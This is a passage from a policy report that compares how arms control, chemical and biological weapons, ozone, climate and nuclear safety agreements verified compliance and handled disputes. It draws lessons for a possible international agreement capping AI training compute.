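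For frontier AI, a survey experiment would be quicker. Researchers could show respondents an agreement between the United States and China to cap training compute, randomly described as a political commitment, a treaty without a court or a treaty with one. They could separately vary whether international inspectors or national intelligence agencies check compliance. All respondents would then read that exceeding the cap would bring a large advantage, and say whether their own government should keep to the cap. Comparing the two treaties would isolate the court's effect on public opinion, provided that everyone read the same description of the cap and its duration. Otherwise, respondents might assume that a treaty with a court was stricter in other ways too.

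Such an experiment would need roughly 1,600 people for each legal form to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference, if about half of respondents supported compliance. Researchers should also survey legislators and officials, who would have more influence than the public over whether a government kept to the cap.

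## Arms control cases of verification by consultation

Since 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, have signed arms treaties that no court could enforce, with each side judging the other's compliance for itself. Most governments have taken a similar approach to biological weapons. By contrast, two agreements, on chemical weapons and on Iran's nuclear programme, provided for much stronger inspection.

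| Agreement | Core duty | Sources of information | Forum for disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963) | No nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space or under water | Each party's own detectors | Ordinary diplomatic channels |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (1972) | No nationwide defence against long-range missiles | National technical means | Standing Consultative Commission |
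| Biological Weapons Convention (BWC, 1972) | No biological weapons | Voluntary annual reports and national intelligence | Consultative meetings, then the UN Security Council |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (1987) | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Data exchange, inspections until 2001, national technical means | Special Verification Commission |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC, 1993) | No chemical weapons | Declarations and international inspectors | Executive Council |
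| New START (2010) | At most 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each | Data exchange, inspections, national technical means | Bilateral Consultative Commission |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | Limits on Iran's uranium enrichment | IAEA inspectors | Joint Commission |

### The 1963 test ban

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could detect underground explosions but couldn't always distinguish them from earthquakes, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that neither number came from a technical expert. Each government was deciding how much doubt it could accept, knowing that every visit was also a chance to spy.

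They never agreed on the number of inspections. The treaty they signed that August bans tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. It does not ban most underground tests, which needed inspectors to verify.

The treaty forbids an underground explosion that spreads radioactive debris beyond the testing state's borders. In January 1965, detectors picked up debris over Japan from a Soviet underground explosion in Kazakhstan. The US government asked Moscow for an explanation but did not pursue the matter further. Some American tests leaked too, and presumably neither side wanted to lose the treaty over a small release.

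The treaty's original parties, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, never tested in the atmosphere again. But they carried out hundreds of tests underground, so their weapons kept improving. They had made the treaty easy to verify by making it shallower, the trade-off that Raustiala describes.

Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to explain why better instruments didn't settle the argument about underground tests. A state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Opponents of a full ban assumed that the geology and engineering would favour a state trying to cheat, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to hide a test this way and how serious the consequences of getting caught would be. Both sides had real technical arguments, but they couldn't use science to decide how much risk to accept.

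Scientists had more success with the narrower question of how large underground nuclear tests were. In a 1974 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, the force of 150,000 tonnes of TNT. The Reagan administration later said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit. Many seismologists thought the American estimates were too high, because seismic waves travel more efficiently through the rock at the Soviet test site than in Nevada. In 1988 each side measured an explosion at the other's test site. Two years later they agreed on new verification rules and brought the treaty into force.

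### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The ABM Treaty was meant to keep both countries vulnerable to retaliation, so that neither would be tempted to strike first. Large radars were a particular concern because they take years to build and can guide defensive missiles as well as warn of an attack. The treaty therefore allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward.

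Each side monitored the other with its national technical means, chiefly satellites, and promised not to obstruct the other side's monitoring. The Standing Consultative Commission was a *consultative commission*, a standing body in which the parties discuss compliance in private. Officials from the two governments could use it to raise ambiguous activities, volunteer information and agree on procedures for dismantling weapons, but neither side could outvote the other.

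The commission resolved several problems in the 1970s. After the United States complained that the Soviet Union seemed to be testing an air-defence radar against ballistic missiles, the tests stopped. The Soviet Union objected that shelters American crews had put over missile silos during construction blocked the view from above. The United States defended the shelters as protection from the weather but eventually made them smaller. In both cases, the accused government could change its behaviour without admitting a violation.

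In July 1983, US intelligence detected a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border. General Richard Ellis, the American representative on the Standing Consultative Commission, told his Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, that the radar violated the ABM Treaty, according to The Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*. Moscow replied that the station was for tracking space vehicles, but a secret US report that the newspaper obtained concluded that the radar couldn't do that job.

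By then the commission had lost much of its influence. Everard's *Arms Control Discourse* describes it as very active under President Carter but heavily downplayed during Reagan's first term, when public accusations of Soviet cheating made useful discussion harder. The radar was still standing when the two governments held their five-yearly review of the treaty in August 1988.

The American delegation entered the review with one demand, a firm commitment to take the radar down. The United States' *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) records more than five years of complaints, in the commission and through other channels. Construction had slowed, but the United States insisted that even a complete freeze wouldn't correct the violation. It threatened to declare a material breach and refused to conclude any new agreement on strategic arms while the radar existed. According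 to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks, the chief US delegate, William Burns, proposed ending the review without a joint statement.

Moscow tried to settle the dispute without admitting a violation. It handed the station to the Soviet Academy of Sciences and offered various compromises, which Washington rejected. Soviet officials also considered dismantling the equipment in exchange for an American promise to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* thought the dispute had become a matter of "face", with each side determined not to back down. American officials were also looking for a settlement. The State Department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a memorandum to Secretary of State George Shultz, suggested letting the Soviet Union salvage part of its investment for other uses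 and issuing a joint statement on the treaty.

In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told parliament that the radar was "an open violation of ABM" (*Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*, Los Angeles Times, 1989). He defended the decision to dismantle the station, arguing that this would save the treaty, open the way to an agreement on strategic weapons, and give Moscow the right to demand answers about American radars in Greenland and England (Los Angeles Times, 1989). The United States and the Soviet Union signed the strategic weapons agreement, START I, in 1991.

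This is the best case for consultation against a deliberate breach, but talking probably did not decide the outcome. The complaint made little progress for years, until a new Soviet leadership wanted something that Washington was withholding. The delay did little military harm because satellites had found the radar long before anybody could use it. Governments trying to stop the training of a dangerous AI model might have only weeks or months.

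The ABM Treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew to build missile defences. It gave the required six months' notice, so there was no breach for a commission to discuss.

### The INF Treaty and the missile that ended it

Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991. They told each other how many they had and where, and inspectors visited bases and watched the gates of missile factories. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, and after that each side relied on its own intelligence.

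In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. Russia denied it and complained that the United States wouldn't provide details. The United States was trying to protect its intelligence sources and didn't publicly name the missile until late 2017. By the American account, Russia first tested the missile at long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and then at shorter range from a mobile launcher. Each test could look lawful on its own, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a banned range.

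The Special Verification Commission met in 2016 for the first time in 13 years, and again in 2017, but the parties did not agree even on basic facts. Russia made accusations of its own, the most serious being that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. In January 2019 Russia put the 9M729 on display and gave its range as 480 kilometres. American officials did not attend, saying that a static display would not show how far the missile could fly. The United States withdrew from the treaty that August.

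Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failure to detect violations in the systems built for the INF Treaty, START I and New START. There were few attempts at serious violations, such as developing a banned type of missile. This record is encouraging, although it would not include violations that nobody detected. But in the INF case, detection led to five years of argument and then the end of the treaty.

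The Krasnoyarsk radar and the 9M729 missile also differ in whether satellite images could prove a violation. The ABM Treaty restricted where a radar could stand, which anyone with a photograph and a map could check. The INF Treaty restricted how far a missile could fly. A government could judge that only from test data, which it might not be able to share without exposing how it had collected them. Where possible, drafters can choose duties that are checkable from satellite images.

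### New START: suspension and expiry

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and a combined 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. Each country could inspect the other's nuclear facilities up to 18 times a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). The parties exchanged data twice a year and notified each other when missiles moved. By early 2023 they had carried out 328 inspections and sent more than 25,000 notifications. Officials worked out practical problems in the Bilateral Consultative Commission.

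The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. When the United States tried to restart them in August 2022, six months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused, citing Western restrictions on travel by its inspectors. The consultative commission could have dealt with visas and flights, but Russia also postponed the meeting planned for that November.

On 21 February 2023, President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending New START, while promising to keep to its central limits. *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now* (Drozdenko, 2026) describes the suspension as an attempt to use the treaty as leverage against American aid to Ukraine. The treaty had a clause allowing withdrawal but none allowing suspension, and the United States called the suspension legally invalid. It responded with countermeasures, withholding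 its own data and notifications and revoking the visas of Russian inspectors. Because the United States kept to the warhead limit, it could reciprocate without restarting the arms race.

Both governments knew less as a result. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes a US assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. Satellites can count silos and submarines, but only an inspector at the base can count the warheads on a missile. Without inspections, the United States could neither confirm this nor rule it out.

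The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the US and Russian nuclear arsenals without legally binding limits for the first time in decades. In September 2025, Russia had offered to observe the treaty's limits for another year, without verification. President Donald Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but the Federation of American Scientists found no sign of a formal reply before the deadline. According to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026), Trump instead called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" on the day of expiry.

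Nothing binding has replaced New START. The Trump administration wants China to join any new agreement, but China argues that its arsenal is much smaller. On 19 November 2026 the leaders of the United States, Russia and China met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls this promise useful but far from sufficient. The three countries already have such a dialogue with Britain and France, which has produced no tangible results on disarmament since 2010. Negotiations on a successor treaty had not begun by early December.

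### A ban on biological weapons without inspectors

Almost every state has joined the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which bans them from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. Inspecting for these weapons is difficult. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, cited by Daley, point out that a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and that the building around it may contain unrelated trade secrets.

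Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have three main ways to check on each other, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* They can exchange voluntary annual reports, consult under Article V, and complain to the Security Council under Article VI. A separate mechanism allows the UN Secretary-General to investigate alleged use of biological weapons. According to the 2025 annual report by the convention's small support staff, 113 parties filed the annual reports, and 74 of those parties restricted access to theirs.

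The Soviet Union broke the convention. Soon after signing, it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation at the centre of a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When the United States asked for an explanation, Moscow blamed contaminated meat. A complaint to the Security Council would have faced a Soviet veto, and Washington didn't file one.

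The programme came to light largely through insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described it. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, and Russia agreed to exchange visits with the United States and Britain. The visits ended a few years later without foreign inspectors gaining access to Russia's military biological sites.

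The parties have held only two formal consultative meetings under Article V. Cuba requested the first in 1997, alleging that an American aircraft had released crop-eating insects called *Thrips palmi* over the island the previous October. The United States replied that the plane had been on its way to Colombia and had released smoke to make itself visible to a Cuban airliner. After the meeting in Geneva, a group of diplomats led by Britain reviewed the evidence and reported that it could not reach a definite conclusion, partly because the subject was technically complex and too much time had passed.

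Russia requested the second meeting in 2022, claiming that American-funded laboratories in Ukraine were developing biological weapons. The United States and Ukraine answered that the laboratories did public health work. The meeting ended in September without consensus. Russia then made the first complaint under Article VI and asked the Security Council to set up an investigation. On 2 November 2022, only Russia and China voted for the proposal. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained.

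Few governments appear to have believed Russia's allegation, but the convention offered no trusted way to test it. This is a problem for accusers and also for innocent states, which can answer every question and still not receive a finding in their favour. According to the United Nations account of a debate in October 2023, China's delegate was still complaining that the United States had not clarified its biological activities.

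### Compliance talks and the American AI proposal

In the 1990s, governments tried to negotiate a protocol that would add inspections to the BWC. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would put biodefence and commercial secrets at risk. In 2022 the parties created a working group on strengthening the convention. The group decides by consensus, so a single government can block its report.

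The BWC Working Group met in August 2026 with a draft report largely complete. Iran and Russia had objected at earlier sessions, but the United States also questioned references to "legally-binding" verification, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). By the end, delegations had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the text. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) identifies export controls on biological materials and technology as one of the most contested subjects.

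The final session is scheduled for 7–11 December 2026, ahead of a review conference in 2027. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) records a warning in August from Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Even if states agree, the draft would take only a modest step on verification by setting up another working group to develop compliance measures, which might or might not be legally binding.

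In a September 2025 speech to the UN General Assembly, President Trump unexpectedly announced that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". A United States (2025) statement the following month broadened this to a "suite" of modern tools for enforcement, verification and implementation. Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw the speech as an opportunity for those who want to strengthen the convention, since Washington had long resisted verification.

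The United States has given few details of the idea. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a critical account by a long-time observer of the talks, notes that the United States submitted no working paper on it to the December 2025 meetings. Instead, it held a lunchtime event where Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno listed possible uses of AI, such as helping governments fill in their annual reports, flagging risky research and screening orders for synthetic DNA. He discussed verification only at the end and did not connect it to AI. CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) reports that the event took place on the sidelines of the annual meeting of the parties, which opened and closed the same day because of Russian procedural objections.

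Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests a more limited version. Software could compare annual reports with scientific papers, patents and purchasing records, and flag gaps for human analysts. A government could then ask about those gaps under Article V. This might make consultations better informed, but a system trained on public data would mostly scrutinise the minority of states that publish their reports. A state running a secret programme could omit it from its papers and reports, as the Soviet Union did.

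Governments also disagree about how to investigate the use of biological or chemical weapons. In October 2026, Russia, China and 16 other countries asked the UN Secretary-General to review the 1989 rules for such investigations, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026). The Secretary-General can open an investigation without a Security Council vote, and a review could weaken that independence as well as modernise the procedures.

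### Two agreements with stronger inspection

The CWC has the inspectorate that the BWC lacks. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversaw the destruction of all declared stockpiles, which was completed in July 2023. A party can also demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another party's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

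No state has demanded a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. An accuser would probably have to reveal some of its intelligence, and an inspection that found nothing could make a guilty state look innocent. The accused might also retaliate with a demand of its own. The threat of inspection may still deter some cheating, but nobody can measure how much.

States have used less confrontational procedures instead. After the 2018 nerve agent attack on the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, Britain invited the OPCW to test samples, and the results confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. In 2021, Britain and 44 other parties sent Russia formal questions about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia had ten days to answer and responded with questions of its own. Five years later, the Foreign, Commonwealth and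 Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* still accused Russia of repeated chemical weapons use.

The OPCW's member states can impose a penalty without a court. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights after the organisation's investigators found that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons. In its statement, Britain welcomes the restoration of those rights under the government that replaced Bashar al-Assad's. But the suspension had not made Assad's government cooperate fully, and the change of regime opened the way to destroying what remained of the chemical weapons programme.

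The Iran deal was a political commitment among Iran, six major powers and the European Union. IAEA inspectors monitored Iran's enrichment plants continuously and could request access to undeclared sites. If Iran objected, five of the eight members of a Joint Commission could decide what Iran had to do, and the whole process could take at most 24 days. Neither Iran nor its allies on the commission could block access by refusing to agree, whereas a party could in the US–Soviet commissions.

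The inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. President Trump nonetheless withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, objecting mainly that its limits would expire and that it did not cover missiles. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later and sharply reduced the inspectors' access in 2021.

The deal did have an unusually strong penalty for violations, because a Security Council resolution let any remaining participant restore UN sanctions against Iran without facing a veto. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month. By then Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The United States also left the ABM and INF treaties, which were legally binding, so the deal's political form may not explain its collapse.

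### What consultation could and could not settle

Consultation worked best when the facts were ambiguous and both governments wanted to keep the agreement. The disputes over silo shelters, air-defence radars and the size of underground explosions met both conditions. Private meetings helped because a government could adjust its conduct without appearing to admit a violation. Joint measurements helped even more in technical disagreements because they gave both sides the same data.

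Deliberate cheating was harder to resolve through consultation. Moscow offered cover stories for the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak, the Krasnoyarsk radar and, if the American evidence is right, the 9M729 missile. It gave up only the radar, which was in plain view, had little military value if the treaty survived, and stood in the way of an agreement that the Soviet leadership badly wanted. An AI agreement would need similar leverage, such as access to chips or markets that the other parties could withhold.

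Consultation did even less when relations broke down for reasons unrelated to the treaty. Russia stopped New START inspections during the war in Ukraine, and the United States left the Iran deal while inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying. Satellites kept working in both cases because they didn't need the other side's cooperation. Relying entirely on data that a party can withhold is therefore risky, however good the data are.

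More intrusive inspection is only a partial answer. Baker recounts that Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon before the 1991 Gulf War even though the IAEA was inspecting its declared sites. The inspections weren't designed to find undeclared ones. Governments then strengthened the system. Baker notes that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones, and that Washington and Moscow accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range weapons. This is an argument for starting an AI agreement with modest checks, provided that a failure in the meantime would not be catastrophic.

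Daley worries that gradual strengthening could be harder for AI, because better analytical software lets inspectors infer more secrets from the same records. The inspected state may then restrict its data, which leaves the other side less certain and more insistent on access. Daley also wants monitoring that catches a banned training run while it is under way and a rapid procedure for challenging it, but none of these treaties settled a serious dispute quickly.

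## Review bodies for ozone, climate and nuclear safety

Arms control commissions mostly dealt with one rival's suspicions about another. The treaties on the ozone layer, the climate and nuclear safety instead require scheduled reviews of every party, even those under no suspicion.

### How a case starts under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol requires its 198 parties to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Under the Kigali Amendment of 2016, most of them must also cut hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), coolants that don't harm the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. Every party must report its production and trade each year. By July 2026, all except Armenia had reported for 2024, according to the *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026) from the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's permanent staff.

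A *compliance committee* is a treaty body that examines a party's failure to comply and recommends help or measures. The Montreal version, the Implementation Committee, consists of ten states that the other parties elect for two years. The rules in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1998) allow three ways to start a case:

- Another party can complain in writing, with supporting evidence.
- The secretariat can raise a possible breach that it notices in the data. It first asks the party to explain, and refers the matter to the committee if it can't resolve it.
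- A party can report itself if it has tried in good faith to comply and failed.

The committee can gather information inside a country only if that country invites it, and a secretariat official said in July 2026 that, as far as he knew, it had never done so. It aims for "an amicable solution" and sends recommendations to the annual Meeting of the Parties, which decides. Members take no part in recommendations on their own cases. At the July meeting, the members from Azerbaijan and Saudi Arabia left the room while the others discussed late data from those two countries.

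The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex V* lists the measures the Meeting of the Parties can take: provide assistance, issue a caution, or suspend specific treaty rights, such as trade or access to funding. A party in breach normally submits an action plan with yearly limits that lead back to compliance. Richer parties finance the Multilateral Fund, which can pay a developing country's extra costs of complying.

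Most cases are modest. Zambia appeared to have exceeded its HFC limit again in 2024 because it had counted some refrigerant mixtures twice. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines used over 80% more HFCs than its limit in 2024 and proposed to return to compliance by 2035. The parties rejected this long delay, and the country submitted a new plan to comply by 2027.

Israel reported its own excess consumption of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), an older family of coolants that damage the ozone layer. It had lifted import limits on them so that hospitals and the armed forces could keep equipment running during the war. Its consumption in 2024, weighted for harm to the ozone layer, was 4.33 tonnes against a limit of 1.60. Consumption fell to 0.47 tonnes in 2025, and Israel is itself paying to replace old equipment.

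### North Korea, from data report to trade ban

North Korea exceeded its HCFC limits in 2019 and submitted a plan to return to compliance by 2023. The parties welcomed the plan in 2020. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXII/6*, they promised to treat North Korea as a party in good standing, still eligible for aid, as long as it worked towards its targets and met them.

It kept to the plan in 2020 and 2022. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/12* gives its figures for the other years, in the same weighted tonnes:

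| Year | Production (limit) | Consumption (limit) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 24.81 (24.80) | 58.03 (58.00) |
| 2023 | 24.77 (0) | 57.76 (33.20) |
| 2024 | 21.61 (17.9) | 51.43 (50.7) |

North Korea's excess in 2021 was trivial, but in 2023, when it should have stopped production, it produced almost as much as in 2021. It came closer to its limits in 2024 mainly because the limits were higher. The committee asked five times for an explanation and a new plan, and at three annual meetings the parties warned that they might restrict trade.

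In November 2025 the parties suspended all HCFC trade between North Korea and the other parties until North Korea complies. They had never used their suspension power before. *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025), by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on environmental talks, records that the parties made the decision without substantial discussion and that North Korea was absent. One delegate called it an escalation from "feel good" approaches to "hard sanctions".

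The ban probably had little practical effect. No party had reported exporting HCFCs to North Korea since 2021, though a few reported small imports from it in 2025. North Korea called the ban wholly unacceptable and argued that its plan had always depended on technical aid, which it never received. The UN agencies that had run projects there confirmed that they had stopped this work because of Security Council sanctions.

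The committee had no precedent for this. In July 2026 it asked the secretariat to set up a reliable channel of communication, through a third party if necessary, and to find out what help the sanctions still allow. So after the first use of punishment under the Protocol, the committee was again considering aid. The whole case rested on data that North Korea had supplied, and if it had reported lower figures, the committee might have had nothing to examine.

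### Emissions that no government reported

Air monitoring gives the parties to the Montreal Protocol a partial check on false reports. It exposed unreported emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, between 2013 and 2019, and the parties resolved that case fairly quickly. They have had less success with HFC-23, a greenhouse gas that factories often create as a by-product of making an HCFC.

Atmospheric measurements imply that the world emitted 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes more HFC-23 in 2023 than governments' reports account for. The excess is equivalent in warming effect to roughly 140 to 200 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The Protocol's scientific panel estimated that 30–50% of the unexplained emissions came from eastern China. Chinese delegates replied that they were working with researchers to find the sources, and asked why other countries weren't investigating their own emissions.

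The parties responded by asking their expert panels for another update. Earth Negotiations Bulletin treats the episode as both evidence that the system can raise an alarm and a threat to trust among the parties. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports that the discrepancy dates back to 2015 and was still a concern when the parties met in Kigali in November 2026. Air monitoring can reveal that some figures are wrong, but identifying which party's figures they are requires a dense network of stations. The Multilateral Fund has now set aside about $11 million for more monitoring.

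### Paris: binding deadlines and voluntary targets

Each party to the Paris Agreement sets its own emissions target but must submit a new national plan every five years and report every two years on its emissions and progress. The second round of progress reports is due by 31 December 2026, though the poorest countries and small island states may report at their discretion, as UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports* explains.

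Under Article 13, a team of technical experts checks each progress report against common reporting rules and suggests improvements. The parties' rules forbid the experts to judge whether a country's target or domestic policies are adequate. Other governments then question the country in a session called the "facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress". EnviroNews Nigeria reported that the experts had finished their first 50 reviews and had over 30 more scheduled for the first half of 2026.

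The Paris Agreement's Article 15 committee deals with missing documents. Its twelve members serve as individual experts, and it can open a case without a complaint. UNFCCC's *Report on the 14th meeting of the PAICC* lists the duties it tracks: keeping a national plan on file, submitting the mandatory reports, taking part in the questioning session and, for developed countries, giving information on future climate finance. The committee can talk to a government, help it find support, recommend an action plan, and state publicly that the government missed a deadline. It can't impose a penalty, and one state can't bring a case against another.

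Only ten countries met the February 2025 deadline for new national climate plans, according to Hindustan Times' *Cause and effect*. By the end of September 2025, 64 had submitted plans (Hindustan Times, *UN assessment finds nations delaying crucial climate action*, 2025). In July 2026 the total was 149, and 105 parties were meeting the mandatory reporting requirements (UNFCCC, *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee*, 2026).

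The Paris Agreement committee began by sending letters in April 2025 (EnviroNews Nigeria, 2025). By July 2026, twelve countries had ignored its repeated questions about their missing climate plans, so it invited them to its September meeting (Changemakr Asia, *Quarter of countries still missing UN climate plans 18 months after deadline*, 2026). In its next annual report, it named the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Senegal and North Korea, which had submitted neither a plan nor a progress report and had answered none of its messages. It invited them to a meeting in early 2027. About 30 states still had no new plan at that point, according to UA.News' *Paris Agreement Committee names three countries without NDCs*.

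It is hard to tell how much the committee contributed to the rise from ten plans to 149. The UN's climate chief had already told governments that September 2025 was the date that mattered for the next UN assessment, so many of them were probably never going to rush to submit by February. The threat of being named may have prompted a few small states to submit, but most of the late plans would probably have arrived without it.

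A bigger problem is that the plans themselves are too weak. Carrying out all 154 that the UN had received by August 2026 would cut global emissions by 6% by 2035, far short of the 60% cut from 2019 levels that scientists consider necessary to limit warming to 1.5°C (Geo News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026)). The International Court of Justice's 2025 opinion sets a demanding standard for these plans, but the committee has no power to apply it.

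The Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, was stricter. UNFCCC (2005) describes its compliance committee, which had a facilitative branch and an enforcement branch. If a country missed its target, the enforcement branch could deduct 1.3 tonnes from its future allowance for each excess tonne. Canada, which was far above its target, gave notice of withdrawal in December 2011. The penalty didn't keep Canada in the treaty, though it probably wasn't the main reason Canada left, since meeting the target would itself have been expensive.

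*New generation of environmental noncompliance procedures and the question of legitimacy* argues that newer compliance procedures are legitimate because they help parties comply and exclude drastic suspensions of a party's rights.

### Nuclear regulators as each other's reviewers

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, covers civil nuclear power plants on land. It has no compliance committee, so the parties review each other directly. Every three years each of them must report on how it is carrying out the treaty, as the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *ONR delegation attends Vienna Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) explains for Britain. The most recent meeting ran from 13 to 24 April 2026, and the Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026) sets out the steps:

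1. The parties had to submit national reports by 1 September 2025.
2. They could send each other written questions until 15 December, and had until 16 March 2026 to answer.
3. In Vienna they split into seven groups, each mixing countries with large, small and no nuclear programmes. Every group discussed its members' reports and agreed by consensus on a review of each country.
4. All the parties then adopted a summary report, also by consensus.

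The parties asked 5,481 written questions and answered about 99% of them. The groups identified 164 challenges, 22 good practices and 207 areas of good performance, and made 57 suggestions. Of the 98 parties, 13 submitted no report and another 11 were late. None of the 13 has a nuclear power plant, so their failure to report is weak evidence about reactor safety. It is more worrying that China, which has one of the world's largest reactor fleets, reported late, and that Bangladesh, which is building its first plant, did not answer the questions it received.

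Reviewers depend heavily on what a country tells them. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) states that the regulator produced the American report jointly with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. The debates are confidential, but some countries publish a good deal. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* page, for example, includes Canada's report, its answers and its peers' review. Others release only a flattering summary. Lithuania's regulator, VATESI, for example, announced in *Lithuania’s success in implementing the provisions of the Convention on Nuclear Safety* that everyone at the meeting agreed the country was properly fulfilling its obligations.

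The review became political when Russia tried to report on Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which Russian forces have occupied since March 2022, as its own. The *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) rejected this attempt and warned that it could undermine the whole review. The summary report, which needed Russia's agreement, mentions only that "one Contracting Party" had lost control of an installation through armed conflict. A footnote adds that some parties disagreed about the reporting. The next review meeting is in April 2029.

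### How the three systems compare

| | Montreal Protocol | Paris Agreement | Convention on Nuclear Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent information | Air monitoring, which can expose false totals but often can't identify the source | Experts check national figures for consistency | Very little; peers question a country's own account |
| Publicity | Committee reports are public, without confidential data | Plans, reports and expert reviews are public; the committee has named three silent states | Debates are confidential; a party can keep its report off the IAEA website |
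| Frequency | Annual data, two committee meetings a year | Plans every five years, reports every two | Every three years |
| Money | A fund pays developing countries' extra costs of complying | Grants help pay for reports; emission cuts depend on other finance | No compliance fund; the IAEA offers technical help |
| Consequences | Aid, cautions, suspension of treaty rights | Help and public findings | Suggestions from peers |

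*Paris Agreement Progress* (2025), by the American climate policy organisation C2ES, notes that a special initiative secured funding for every developing country's first two reports under the Paris Agreement. A government that still doesn't report probably lacks staff or interest, and a letter is a reasonable first response in either case.

### Does review work only where compliance is cheap or paid for?

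Downs and colleagues think that high compliance often reflects promises that are easy to keep, and the climate and nuclear safety agreements offer plenty of support for this view. Parties to the Paris Agreement set their own targets. Countries with reactors want to avoid accidents whatever the treaty requires. In 2015, the parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety could not agree on a Swiss proposal to require safety upgrades at existing plants, so they adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

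Even the Montreal Protocol owes much of its success to money. North Korea stopped meeting its targets after its aid ended. The HFC-23 discrepancy began in 2015, the year a market in carbon credits for destroying the gas closed. The Protocol's technical panel noted the coincidence but cautioned that any link would be speculative.

A funding cut may soon test the objection. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027–2029, of which only $360 million is new money (allAfrica's *Rwanda*). The previous three-year budget was a record $965 million, and the treaty's technical panel had estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion (allAfrica). If compliance falls, the critics will have a stronger case.

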